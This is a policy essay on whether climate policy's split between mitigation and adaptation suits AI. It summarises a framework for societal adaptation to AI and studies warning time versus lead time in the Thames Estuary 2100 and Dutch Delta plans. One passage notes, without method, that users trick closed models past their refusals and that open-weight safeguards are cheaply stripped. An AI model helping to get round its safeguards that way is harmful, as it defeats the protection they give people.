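# Does the climate policy split between mitigation and adaptation work for rapid AI change?

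## How climate policy divides mitigation from adaptation, and how AI policy borrowed the division

Climate policy has two halves. Mitigation reduces the cause of the harm by cutting net greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation adjusts society so that a given amount of warming does less damage. Replacing a coal plant with wind turbines is mitigation, and raising a sea dike is adaptation. Since about 2024, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy have applied the same division to AI. They want both limits on AI systems and defences in the society that has to live with them. Whether the division works for AI depends heavily on how much notice society gets. Climate adaptation often has decades, and critics doubt that adaptation to AI will have enough time.

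### Mitigation, adaptation and suffering

Governments included both mitigation and adaptation in the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), in force since March 1994. *Article 4* requires every party to publish and keep updating programmes with measures that address emissions and the "sinks" (such as forests) that take gases out of the air, and measures that facilitate adequate adaptation. The treaty's list of definitions includes neither term, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines both. Its *Annex I Glossary* defines mitigation as "a human intervention to reduce emissions or enhance the sinks of greenhouse gases". Adaptation, for human societies, means adjusting to the present or expected climate to limit the damage and make use of any benefits.

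The word "expected" matters because it includes adaptation to harm that hasn't happened yet. A city can raise a dike against a sea level it has never had before if someone can roughly predict that level. Adaptation is proactive when it comes before the harm and reactive when it responds to it.

John Holdren, an environmental scientist who then headed the American Association for the Advancement of Science and later advised President Obama, gave the best-known summary of how mitigation and adaptation relate. "We basically have three choices: mitigation, adaptation and suffering," he said, as quoted in Viewpoint Vancouver's *The Daily Alarm* (2007). He expected some of each, in a mix not yet settled, and said that more mitigation would mean less need for adaptation and less suffering.

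A few months later Holdren (2007), in *Meeting the Climate-Change Challenge*, a set of slides for a UN commission, explained why neither mitigation nor adaptation would be enough alone. It was too late for mitigation to prevent substantial change, and adaptation alone would fail because most adaptive measures cost more and work less well as the change grows. His definition of mitigation covers the pace of climate change as well as its size. Article 2 of the climate treaty, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, similarly sets the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a safe level within a time-frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally. The idea of slowing a change so that adaptation can keep up therefore predates the AI debate.

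Adaptation has limits. The IPCC distinguishes a hard limit, where no adaptive action can avert an intolerable risk, from a soft limit, where options may exist but are not currently available. The risk that remains after both mitigation and adaptation is called residual risk. Adaptation can also backfire, which the IPCC glossary calls maladaptation. A climate blogger's essay, *Is An Ounce of Mitigation Worth a Pound of Adaptation?*, passes on an example from Bangladesh, where levees along the Jamuna river attract more people to the floodplain, so more would die if a levee broke.

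### The same split for AI

Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves, Heim and Anderljung applied the division to AI in a 2024 paper, revised in 2025. They say most existing AI safety policy is meant to affect which capabilities developers build and who gets access to them. They call such measures capability-modifying interventions, which correspond to mitigation. Adaptation to AI means reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. Bernardi's post on the paper, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, makes the climate parallel explicit, with emission cuts as mitigation and flood defences and new crops as adaptation.

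The framework divides the path to harm into five steps. First, somebody develops an AI system with a certain capability. The capability then diffuses, or spreads from its first developers to many users. Somebody uses it harmfully, intentionally or not. This causes an initial harm, and then a wider impact. Capability-modifying interventions act on development and diffusion, and the three adaptive interventions act on the later steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence blocks or reduces the initial harm, and remedy limits the wider impact.

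Bernardi uses the example of spear phishing, fraud by e-mails tailored to the recipient, and assumes that an AI system can largely automate it. He goes through the three adaptive interventions for this case. The obvious interventions for development and diffusion are the usual safeguards on a model.

| Step | In the phishing case | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that can write convincing scam e-mails | Capability-modifying: train the model to refuse such requests |
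| Diffusion | Many people gain access to the model | Capability-modifying: keep the model on the developer's servers and monitor what users ask of it |
| Use | Fraudsters send the e-mails | Avoidance: laws with visible enforcement, better detection of misuse |
| Initial harm | A recipient gives away login details | Defence: better spam filters, public awareness |
| Impact | The victim loses money | Remedy: insurance or compensation |

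Avoidance has no real match in climate policy, because laws can deter fraudsters but not storm surges. But fraudsters, unlike the sea, can also change their methods once filters improve. Remedy fits the climate vocabulary poorly too, because climate diplomats debate losses on a separate track, known as Loss and Damage, for which governments set up the Warsaw Mechanism in 2013. "Adaptation to AI" therefore includes some measures that help only after the harm, so a claim that society can adapt may imply less protection than a reader used to flood defences would assume.

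Bernardi gives three reasons for wanting adaptation. First, training gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve, so small groups and perhaps individuals could one day build dangerous systems, in more jurisdictions than anyone could police. Second, safeguards fail. Users trick closed models into answering requests they should refuse, thieves could steal a model's parameters, and anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download, run and alter. Third, capabilities are dual-use. The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so restricting it hinders both.

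The argument that training is getting cheaper is the AI version of Holdren's "too late", and it is weaker for the newest systems than for older ones. Cheaper training makes a capability spread eventually, but the argument doesn't establish how soon. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, still come from a small number of developers. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when people know a dangerous capability is coming but few have it yet. The arguments about fallible safeguards and dual use, however, apply from the day a model is released.

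The five authors define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. Climate planners follow much the same cycle, but the authors expect it to be harder to carry out with AI because the technology moves fast, the impacts may be very large, and the path from an AI system to a harm is often less direct than the path from emissions to warming. Problems may arise faster than society can put solutions in place, and even a short lapse could allow irreversible damage.

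Bernardi's own example of successful adaptation, road safety, illustrates the difficulty. Road deaths rose with the number of cars until around 1970, then began to fall even as car numbers kept growing. He credits crumple zones, seat belts, airbags, safety campaigns and speed limit enforcement. The adaptation succeeded, but it was reactive and came after decades of rising deaths.

### Attempts to measure resilience

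If resilience is a capacity, it should be measurable. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) try to measure it in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* with three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers background conditions, such as how far a country relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after a shock, such as incident response, stocks of medical countermeasures and how quickly organisations install security patches. Adaptive capacity covers slower policy, such as a pipeline of trained security staff or screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

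Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They left out loss of control over AI because the definitions were too undeveloped to measure against. They found gaps, including in medical stockpiling and the cyber workforce, but produced no overall score. Without an ideal level of resilience, or comparable scores for other countries, nobody can tell whether Australia's results are good enough. The framework also records only what a country has at one date. It cannot show how long the country would need to build what it lacks, which may be more useful to know when AI is changing fast.

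Later work has done more to broaden the subject than to settle it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and warns that "societal resilience" could become an empty buzzword. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as a further layer of defence behind technical safeguards and judges current efforts uneven and largely untested. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues for resilience partly because other forms of governance may need significant time to mature, which supports resilience only if it matures sooner.

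### Where the comparison strains

Other writers have compared AI with climate change, and the difference they repeatedly raise is pace. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from the time of the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, described several similarities. In both cases, many harms arise through one channel (greenhouse gases or AI capability), many parties contribute, and no level of action is clearly enough. The essay recommended a long-term approach, on the ground that the really serious risks lay in the medium and long term. It also acknowledged that AI would probably move faster than the climate, possibly much faster, in which case safety work would have to speed up or regulation would have to slow AI down.

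The same essay lists measurement as a difference between climate change and AI. Scientists can use thermometers to settle how much the world has warmed, but they have no such instrument for AI capability. They do have a rough gauge in the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. However, planners need to know about harm, and a longer time horizon does not translate directly into a particular harm.

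By 2026 the tone was more urgent. An article that year by an energy policy researcher in the magazine Resources called AI "climate change on steroids" because its effects would be global, possibly irreversible, and carry some chance of catastrophe. The article borrows economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument about climate, that even an unlikely catastrophe can justify a strong policy. But the greatest climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, while some AI experts describe catastrophes within several years, so the author wants risk reduction to begin immediately. On jobs, the article predicts that workers and institutions will struggle with the rate of change, a view the author calls "somewhat amateur". It recommends wage insurance, retraining and a public wealth fund, but admits that many good climate and energy policies have gone unadopted for years. A similar delay with these measures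 would leave workers without their protection.

A climate campaigner's essay of the same year, *Notes from the other existential risk*, directly takes up Bernardi and colleagues' argument. Climate activists long treated adaptation as surrender because they feared it would weaken the will to mitigate, and the campaigner does not want AI safety to repeat the mistake. The essay also notes where the parallel fails. Greenhouse gases come from billions of emitters, whereas in AI only a few leading developers and perhaps one or two dozen governments count, "at least for now". This concentration makes AI easier to control at the source, and if it lasts, capability-modifying measures will stay feasible for longer than the argument from cheaper training suggests. However, restraint is harder to argue for in AI, because people claim that AI could cure cancer and nobody claimed that of fossil fuels.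 There may also be no time to build the scientific consensus that reassured climate policymakers.

The incentives to adapt may also differ between climate and AI. *Is An Ounce of Mitigation Worth a Pound of Adaptation?* points out that the benefits of climate adaptation are local and come fairly soon, which gives a coastal town its own reasons to build a dike. But *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* reports the argument that the benefits of resilience to AI spread so widely that each party tends to invest too little. If that is right, AI adaptation will start later than it could, however much warning there is.

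### Warning time and lead time

"AI moves faster than the climate" is true and settles less than it seems to. A fast technology can still leave time for a quick measure, and a slow change can outrun a very slow one. What decides the matter is how two periods compare. Warning time runs from the point at which a harm becomes foreseeable enough to act on until the harm arrives. Lead time runs from the decision to take a protective measure until the measure works. A measure can be ready in advance only if

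warning time ≥ lead time.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee success, because any delay between the warning and the decision uses up warning time. Suppose banks learn that a model able to automate spear phishing will be widely available in six months. A new filter that takes three months to build will be ready in time if work starts within three months, but a compensation law that takes two years will be late even if the legislature starts on the day of the warning. Whether society "has time to adapt to AI" therefore depends on the measure, even for a single harm.

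Climate planners often use a measure's lead time to set a decision point, the observed level of change at which they must start the measure to have it ready in time. Better forecasts and early testing of new models lengthen the warning time, and money and prior planning can shorten the lead time. AI may also speed up defensive work, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance between offensive and defensive capabilities as uncertain.

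When the warning is too short for a measure, these courses remain:

- Society can react afterwards. This is tolerable where the first harms are small enough to learn from and repair. It is a poor plan for harms that are irreversible, or that reach everyone at once.
- Governments or developers can slow the change, which lengthens the warning time. For AI that means a capability-modifying intervention, such as delaying a model's development or restricting access to it.
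- General-purpose protection may already be in place. It needs no warning of the particular harm, though somebody must have paid for it earlier. Holdren noted that adaptation measures tend to be worth having anyway: buildings strengthened against storm surges also stand up better to earthquakes, and stronger public health systems reduce disease in general. Backup power in hospitals does similar work against a cyber attack on the grid, whether or not AI had a part in it.
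- Otherwise people bear the loss, which is Holdren's third choice. In the IPCC's terms many of these cases would be soft limits, since a suitable measure may exist and simply not be available by the date of the harm.

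## The Thames Estuary plan: how adaptation uses decades of notice

Thames Estuary 2100 is the British government's plan for protecting London and the Thames Estuary from tidal flooding until the end of the century and beyond. The Environment Agency, which manages flood defence in England, began work on it in 2002, and the environment ministry approved it in 2012. The area has 1.42 million residents and £321 billion of residential property, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years. Nine large barriers and gates and 330 km of walls and embankments protect these people and homes. The largest barrier is the Thames Barrier at Woolwich, a row of steel gates that operators can raise across the river.

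The main danger is a storm tide. Low pressure and strong winds over the North Sea raise the water in a surge that can add one to three metres to the tide in the estuary. Upstream of the Barrier, the river walls hold back ordinary high tides, and operators close the gates against storm tides. Downstream, the walls must hold back both. The Barrier is high enough to protect central London against a storm tide with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year, but that protection weakens as the sea rises.

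London built these defences in response to a 1953 flood that caused heavy damage and loss of life along the eastern estuary. Planning and building them took about 30 years, and most of that time passed before construction. Officials chose the Woolwich site only in the late 1960s, and work began in 1974, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site. The 2100 plan is an attempt to start the next round of work before a flood forces it.

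### Why the planners stopped relying on one forecast

Engineers traditionally size a sea defence to the best available forecast of water levels over its lifetime. The Thames planners didn't trust any single forecast enough to do this. The climate models of the time left out some of the ways ice sheets lose ice, so they probably underestimated sea-level rise. Scientists were also unsure how warming would affect the path of North Atlantic storms. A barrier costs billions and lasts for generations, so building it too low could lead to flooding or an early replacement, and building it too high would waste public money on unneeded protection.

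The planners used a range of scenarios for how much peak water levels in a storm tide would rise. Their central case was 90 cm by 2100. This figure came from government guidance and was fairly cautious, since it matched the top of the "likely" range in the 2009 national projections. Their worst case was initially 4.2 m, which experts had reached by combining the largest plausible contribution from every known source without considering how the sources were correlated. New modelling and evidence about ancient sea levels later lowered the worst case to 2.7 m. Experts judged a rise that large very unlikely, though it was not a strict maximum.

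The planners found that they didn't have to choose a barrier at once, which the gap between 90 cm and 2.7 m would have made very difficult. The worst case changed the ranking of the long-term options, but neither it nor the cut from 4.2 m to 2.7 m changed the work they recommended for the next few decades. They had started by working out the water level at which each part of the defences would stop giving enough protection, and they used the projections mainly to estimate when the water would reach that level.

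### From thresholds to decision points

David Ramsbottom, an engineer at the consultancy HR Wallingford, and Tim Reeder of the Environment Agency described the method while the plan was still in preparation. Simplified, the procedure of Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, runs as follows:

1. Identify what drives the flood risk, such as climate change, ageing walls or new building on the floodplain.
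2. Choose indicators that track each driver, such as mean sea level.
3. Find the threshold, the value of the indicator at which the present defences stop being good enough.
4. List the measures that could restore protection at that threshold.
5. Estimate each measure's lead time, including planning as well as construction.
6. Monitor the indicator, project when it will reach the threshold, and count back by the lead time. The result is the decision point.

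Because the projection is uncertain, planners draw a band around it and base the decision point on the band's early edge. They accept some risk of building too soon in order to reduce the risk of building too late.

The following example uses invented rates. Suppose London needs a new barrier once the sea has risen 90 cm, and the barrier takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises at a steady rate,

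decision level = threshold − (rate of rise × lead time).

| Illustration, starting from zero rise | 6 mm a year | 12 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rise during the 30-year lead time | 18 cm | 36 cm |
| Level at which the decision falls | 72 cm | 54 cm |
| Years until the decision | 120 | 45 |
| Years until the barrier must work | 150 | 75 |

If the sea rises twice as fast, the time until the barrier must work halves, but the time before planners must decide to build it falls from 120 years to 45. Construction takes 30 years in both cases, so all the lost time comes out of the period for watching and learning. At 30 mm a year, the sea would reach 90 cm in 30 years, and planners would have to decide on the first day. At any faster rate, the barrier would be late even if they did.

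Underestimating the rate can also make the barrier late. Planners who expect 6 mm a year will wait until the sea has risen 72 cm. If it is rising at 12 mm a year, it will rise the last 18 cm in 15 years, and the barrier will be finished 15 years late. Seas don't rise at a steady rate, and when the rise accelerates, planners have to use the rate they expect during construction instead of the one they have measured so far.

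The Agency monitors ten indicators:

- sea level
- extreme water levels
- river flows
- the condition of the defences
- how often and how reliably the Thames Barrier closes
- the population and buildings at risk, and the policies that apply to them
- where the estuary is wearing away or silting up
- the area of wildlife habitat
- the estuary's worth to society, culture and business
- what residents and organisations think about flooding

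Sea level and extreme water levels matter most for the timing of large works, but there is also a threshold for how often the Barrier closes. The Agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, because frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance and disrupt shipping. Raising the walls upstream would reduce closures by allowing operators to let higher tides through. The need for higher walls in central London therefore depends partly on how often the Barrier, several miles downriver, can safely close.

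### Buying time and keeping options open

The planners grouped the possible measures into four broad pathways through the century. In one pathway, a rise in water levels of 20 to 30 cm would require raising some of the smaller defences. At 60 to 70 cm, operators could turn the Barrier's gates past their normal position to hold back higher water, and builders would restore high temporary walls upstream. At 80 to 90 cm, engineers would have to improve the Barrier itself. This pathway copes with a rise of about 2.3 m, but the original worst case of 4.2 m would require a barrage across the estuary.

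The pathways require the same work until the rise passes 50 cm, and even then planners can switch from one to another at low cost. A planner in 2012 could therefore approve the shared first steps without knowing whether the rise this century would be 90 cm or 2.7 m.

Those first steps are mostly repairs and modest improvements to existing defences, which pay for themselves under almost any scenario. In the planners' appraisal, even the minimum programme returned £88 of benefit for every £1 spent. According to the Environment Agency, the first ten years of work, on defences some of which were over 100 years old, was worth over £450 million in total.

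Other measures give planners more time without requiring a large structure. Ramsbottom and Reeder suggested giving new walls foundations strong enough for later raising, and doing some design work early to shorten the lead time. Better tide forecasts would also help, because operators close the gates as a precaution when they are unsure how high the water will rise. The plan assumes forecasts will be accurate to within 20 cm by 2040. If forecasters miss that target, the upstream walls may have to go up sooner.

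Keeping the plan flexible has drawbacks. The Environment Agency has to secure land for a possible new barrier by 2050, in an area where demand for land is very high. Until it chooses an option, it needs rights to the land for all of them, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Patching old defences can also cost more in the end than replacing them early. The planners judged the delay worthwhile because the benefits of an expensive new barrier were so uncertain.

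### Why the decision moved from 2050 to 2040

The Environment Agency reviews the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, a cycle set out in its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, published in April 2023, changed some of the dates but not the required heights of the defences.

| Step | 2012 plan | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
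| Raise upstream defences, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future of the Thames Barrier | about 2050 | by 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences, second stage | 2100 | 2090 |

The Environment Agency now plans to choose a barrier ten years earlier than it first intended, although the date for having it in place is still 2070. The earlier choice leaves enough time for planning and approval before construction, according to the Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The 2012 dates allowed about 20 years between choosing an option and using it, and the new dates allow 30, roughly what the existing system took after 1953. The Agency had also underestimated the planning time for higher walls downstream, which it raised from 5 years to between 10 and 15.

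The upstream deadline, by contrast, moved because a model run with updated climate data indicated that closures would reach the limit sooner than the original planners had thought. Brand and Haigh describe the model in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. It simulates future closures many times over, allowing for sea-level rise, storm surges and tidal cycles that last several years. The warning time shrank, but a scheduled review caught the change about 25 years before the new deadline.

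The 2070 date may not hold either. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire relayed a Financial Times report that senior Agency officials had told ministers the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because operators were closing it more often than expected. A replacement could take as long as 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. With that lead time, the government would have to decide by 2030 to have a new barrier by 2060, and would have had to decide by 2020 to have one by 2050. An option chosen in 2040 would be ready 10 to 20 years late. Rosanes concludes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the government may have to decide almost at once.

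The new dates are uncertain. They come from officials' views as reported in the press, the published plan still gives 2070, and the Agency replied publicly only that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the Barrier. The same report includes a forecast that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035. Up to mid-2020, however, the Agency had found no statistically significant increase, and only three years had seen more than ten closures, including 2013–14, which had 50. If the forecast is right, closures will reach the Agency's limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. Rosanes also reports that some in the Agency doubt that raising those walls is feasible, given how many landowners would have to take part.

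### What the method depends on

The method needs a measurable indicator that tracks the harm. Tide gauges at Southend-on-Sea, near the mouth of the estuary, recorded a rise of about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018 and about 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. With a measured rate of diffusion, someone planning for AI could do the same subtraction. Even on the Thames, barrier closures vary so much from year to year that a real trend could stay hidden for a long time, and Ramsbottom and Reeder warned that some changes may not show up in monitoring until it is too late to respond. They wanted planners to stay in close contact with the scientists who make the predictions.

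Planners also need a limit on how far the sea might rise, so that they can prepare an option for every plausible level. The Thames planners had one up to 2100, although it rested on expert judgement. Beyond 2100 the range is much wider. A study led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol, reported in Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026), projects a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 m around Britain by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 m by 2300. Its "reasonable worst-case scenario", in which ice sheets become unstable, exceeds 15 m by 2300, far more than any of the Thames options was designed to handle.

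The change must also be slow compared with construction. At the recent rate of 3.6 mm a year, the sea would rise about 11 cm during a 30-year project. The highest official projection, 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100, averages a little over 10 mm a year, or about 31 cm in 30 years. Both rates are slow enough to allow waiting. When the ministry approved the plan in 2012, its 2070 date for a replacement was 58 years away, almost twice the 30-year lead time. London also had strong protection from the existing Barrier, which was originally designed to last until 2030, whereas people in a city with weak defences would have been at risk during the wait.

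Finally, somebody has to keep monitoring for decades and still have the authority and money to act at the end. The Environment Agency has kept up the reviews so far, and the web page for its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) lists a summary of the 15-year monitoring review, added in August 2026. Its control over the defences is less secure, because other organisations and landowners maintain 88% of the fixed defences. In London, an Act of 1879 lets the Agency step in and recover the cost when an owner neglects a wall, but elsewhere it has no express power to force repairs.

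Funding is the larger uncertainty. The Environment Agency promised an investment strategy by 2025, including a proposal for funding a new barrier, yet Rosanes found in 2026 that the £20 billion still had no delivery mechanism. The Thames record is good evidence that a public body can monitor a slow threat, correct its own dates and carry out cheap early work. There is no evidence yet that a government will pay for an expensive new barrier on time, because no government has had to make that choice under the plan and London's existing Barrier was built in response to a flood.

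## The Dutch coast: adaptation when sea level rises faster than planned

London's planners can wait because the sea is rising slowly compared with the time a barrier takes to build. Dutch researchers have examined what would happen to a similar plan if the rise sped up. The Netherlands has about 17 million people, and 26% of its land lies below mean sea level. The 1953 storm that flooded the Thames Estuary killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The country now builds some of its defences to withstand floods with as little as a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year.

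The national plan, the Delta Programme, dates from 2010. Like the Thames plan, it combines early low-cost work with later options and decision points, and it covers a sea level rise of 35 cm to 1 m by 2100. A panel called the Signal Group watches for evidence that the plan needs to change. When the panel warned that faster ice loss in Antarctica could cause a rise beyond that range, the programme commissioned a study of the consequences, published in 2020.

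### What rapid ice loss would do to the plan

The researchers used scenarios in which meltwater splits the floating edges of the Antarctic ice sheet and the exposed ice cliffs then collapse. With moderate greenhouse gas emissions, the median sea level rise along the Dutch coast by 2100 is 1.1 m, and the rise could reach 2 m. With high emissions, the median is 1.95 m and the rise could reach 3 m. In both scenarios, sea level stays close to the level in the existing plan until about 2050 and then rises steeply. Scientists disagree about how likely such a collapse is, and the researchers treated it as an improbable case worth testing.

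The first problem is how much sand the coast would need. The Dutch hold their beaches and dunes in place by adding about 12 million cubic metres of sand a year, while the local sea level rises about 2 mm a year. At 10 mm a year they would need three to four times as much sand, and at 60 mm a year 20 times as much. The rise reaches 60 mm a year only at the end of the century in the high-emission scenario, but adding that much sand would mean almost continuous work on the beaches, and the North Sea may not have enough usable sand.

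Storm surge barriers would also stop working as intended. Engineers designed the Eastern Scheldt Barrier, in the southwest, to close about once a year. Under the present closing rules, it would close 45 times a year with 1 m of sea level rise and stay shut almost permanently with 1.3 m. The Maeslant Barrier, which protects Rotterdam, now closes about once every 15 years. It would close three times a year after a rise of 1 m and 30 times a year after 1.5 m, blocking ships for many weeks of the storm season.

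Operators could let the water rise higher before closing the gates, but then builders would have to raise the river dikes behind them. A closed barrier also holds back the Rhine, so if the barriers stayed shut for good, pumps would have to move the combined flow of the Rhine and Meuse, on average 2,500 cubic metres a second, out to sea. That is more than six times the capacity of the pumps planned for the Afsluitdijk, the large dam in the north. Fresh water would run short because salt water would reach further up the rivers. After 1 m of rise, an inlet at Gouda that supplies 1,100 square kilometres of farmland and towns would be closed for most of every summer half-year.

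The researchers judged the present strategy adequate until about 2050, but some decisions come much earlier. Suppose the government decides to replace the Maeslant Barrier once it closes more than once a year. That would happen around 2075 at the earliest under the plan's own scenarios, but around 2060 in the high-emission scenario. Planning and construction would take 30 years, so the government would have to commit by about 2030, some 20 years before it could tell clearly from tide gauges which scenario the country was in. A decision point based on sea level alone would come too late, so planners would also need to monitor the Antarctic ice.

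### Why a faster rise leaves less time between decisions

A coastal defence lasts until the sea has used up the rise it was built for. At a steady rate,

years of service = rise allowed for ÷ rate of rise.

The IPCC calculates that a measure built for 50 cm above today's sea level would last 90 years with low emissions, 60 years with very high emissions, and 30 years in a high-end case that includes poorly understood ice processes. Engineers expected the Thames Barrier and the Dutch Delta Works, which allow for a similar rise, to last 100 to 200 years. In the Dutch study, each adaptation step of 50 cm after 2050 would last about 20 or even 10 years. Later projections gave about 35 and 25 years, which is easier to manage but still short for a barrier.

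If the next barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, planners can wait for the service life minus 30 years before they start it:

| Service life of a 50 cm step | Time after completion before work on the next step must start |
|---|---|
| 90 years | 60 years |
| 60 years | 30 years |
| 30 years | None |
| 10 years | Work must start 20 years before completion |

In the last case, three barriers would be in planning or construction at once. If the sea rises faster than 50 cm in 30 years, or about 17 mm a year, a country cannot build barriers that each handle 50 cm of rise one after another, however promptly it decides.

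The government can start earlier, run several projects in parallel, or take larger steps. Building for 1 m of sea level rise instead of 50 cm doubles the service life, but the government must spend more before it knows whether it needs the extra height. The Dutch researchers found that fast rise would change which measures to build as well as when, because some intermediate options would be out of date so soon that it would be better to skip them. On the Thames, by contrast, even the worst case left the work for the next few decades unchanged.

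How far a country can rely on small steps depends on the measure. The IPCC's sixth assessment compares coastal measures by planning, construction and service time, and the Dutch study gives figures from projects around the world:

| Measure | Planning and construction | Service life |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge barrier | 20–40 years | 50–200 years |
| Land reclamation | 5–20 years | Over 100 years |
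| Pumping station | 2–10 years | 20–50 years |
| Flood-proof buildings | 2–10 years | 30–150 years |
| Adding sand | Yearly to every 5 years | 1–10 years |
| Planned retreat | Years to decades | Over 100 years |

Adding sand to the coast suits an uncertain future because the Dutch can adjust the volume every few years. But once the volumes become unmanageable, planners need an alternative that takes much longer to put in place, so they have to start on it while the sand still seems to be working.

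### A rising sea has no final level to build for

Most adaptation plans aim at a new fixed state, such as a sea one metre higher. Shayegh, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2016), in *Adapting to rates versus amounts of climate change*, point out that the climate will probably go on changing far into the future. They built an economic model of coastal land to see how the rate of rise alters the best strategy. Carnegie Science's *How fast will we need to adapt to climate change?* (2016) describes the four strategies they compared:

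- People ignore the rise and build on land that will flood.
- They plan for one specific rise and forbid building below that line.
- They expect the sea to keep rising, and ask whether it will reach a building within the building's economic life.
- They put up dikes or sea walls.

Ignoring the rise fails. A fixed no-build zone leaves idle valuable land that people could have used for years before the water came. Dikes only postpone the flooding, though cheap ones can still be worth having. For the remaining strategy, the answer depends on how fast the sea rises, how long a building lasts and how much weight investors give to future income.

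Suppose a warehouse has to earn back its cost over 50 years. If the sea rises 30 cm a century, it will be 15 cm higher by the end of that period. If it rises 30 cm a decade, it will be 1.5 m higher. The same plot could be a sound investment at the slower rate and a bad one at the faster rate, even though the sea starts at the same height. The model assumes that investors bear their own losses. Caldeira himself warned that politically powerful people can sometimes get the rest of society to pay for their flood damage, which can encourage building in the wrong places.

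The sea will keep rising for centuries even after temperatures stabilise. *Adaptation to multi-meter sea-level rise should start now* (Le Cozannet, Nicholls and colleagues, 2023) calls a two-metre rise almost inevitable but puts its date anywhere from one century to two millennia away. The paper argues for rapid emission cuts partly because a slower rise gives more time to adapt.

Smaller, nearer rises in sea level are easier to date than later ones. *Long-term sea-level rise necessitates a commitment to adaptation* (Haasnoot, Winter and colleagues, 2021) estimates that another 15 cm above the 2020 level would leave 83 million people exposed to a 1-in-100-year flood, 21% more than now, if protection and population stayed the same. It projects this rise within about 30 years under moderate emissions and 25 under high emissions. The number at risk doubles after 75 cm, which could come around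 2080, 2100 or 2150 depending on the scenario. A coastal town can therefore be fairly sure when the next rise will come but very unsure about the one after, yet much of what it builds now will still be standing for both.

### Soft and hard limits

Some losses remain however early planners start, because adaptation has hard limits that no amount of money can overcome. The IPCC distinguishes these from soft limits. A low-income country that knows how to build a dike but cannot pay for one has reached a soft limit, which more money would overcome.

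The tidal flats of the Wadden Sea, off the northern Dutch coast, come close to a hard limit. Tides carry sand in through the gaps between the islands, which lets the flats grow as the sea rises. But the tides can carry only so much sand, so once the sea rises faster than about 6 to 10 mm a year, depending on the inlet, the flats start to drown, and adding sand to the outer beaches cannot save them. In the high-emission scenario the rise passes 6 mm a year by 2030, although measured rates are still far lower. The speed of the rise matters more than its total height, since the flats might survive the same rise if it came slowly.

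A soft limit to adaptation can force people to relocate, just as a hard limit can. According to the IPCC's *Responding to Sea Level Rise*, relocation becomes the only feasible option when people can no longer afford protection and have run out of ways to live with the water.

### Notice without money

Governments have known about sea-level rise for decades. In 2025, 172 of 197 countries had a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy, though 36 countries' plans were out of date (International Institute for Sustainable Development [IISD], 2025). The IPCC finds that planning for coastal towns and cities is extensive but effective implementation is not widespread, and calls the difference a "coastal adaptation gap".

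The UN Environment Programme's yearly *Adaptation Gap Report* measures the financial part of the shortfall. The 2026 edition, released on 4 November, estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). International public finance for adaptation was between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in 2024, only about $1 billion more than the year before.

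At the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, governments called for this finance to triple by 2035, to between $85 billion and $120 billion a year. That would cover 20 to 29% of needs, which inflation will have raised to $420 billion by then. Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026) reports that developing countries' own public spending would bring the total to between $154 billion and $189 billion, still less than half of needs. The estimate of needs is less firm than the record of payments because it draws partly on countries' own plans, but even a large error in it would not account for the gap. The estimate also leaves out most of what private firms and households will need, perhaps another $260 billion a year.

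Tripling adaptation funding could cover 49 to 84% of the needs of the least developed countries and small island states, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate adaptation funding falling far short of what countries need* (2026). But loans made up 55% of adaptation finance in 2024, and many borrowers already struggle with debt. Money for losses that adaptation cannot prevent is even scarcer. In the first round of the international Loss and Damage fund, 119 countries asked for $2.8 billion, but the fund had $342 million to allocate.

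Adaptation money often goes to projects whose main purpose is something else. Down To Earth reports that UNEP examined 111 investments by 13 funds and facilities and found a strong adaptation rationale in only 15. UNEP also calls for clearer responsibilities, better coordination between departments and better tracking of results, so more money alone would not be enough.

### How much depends on slow change

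The present shortfall in protection against today's sea levels is usually due to money and institutions, and has little to do with how fast the sea is rising. Le Cozannet and colleagues give the recent global rate of rise as 3.7 mm a year, at which 50 cm takes about 135 years. Every measure in the table of lead times could be completed several times in that period.

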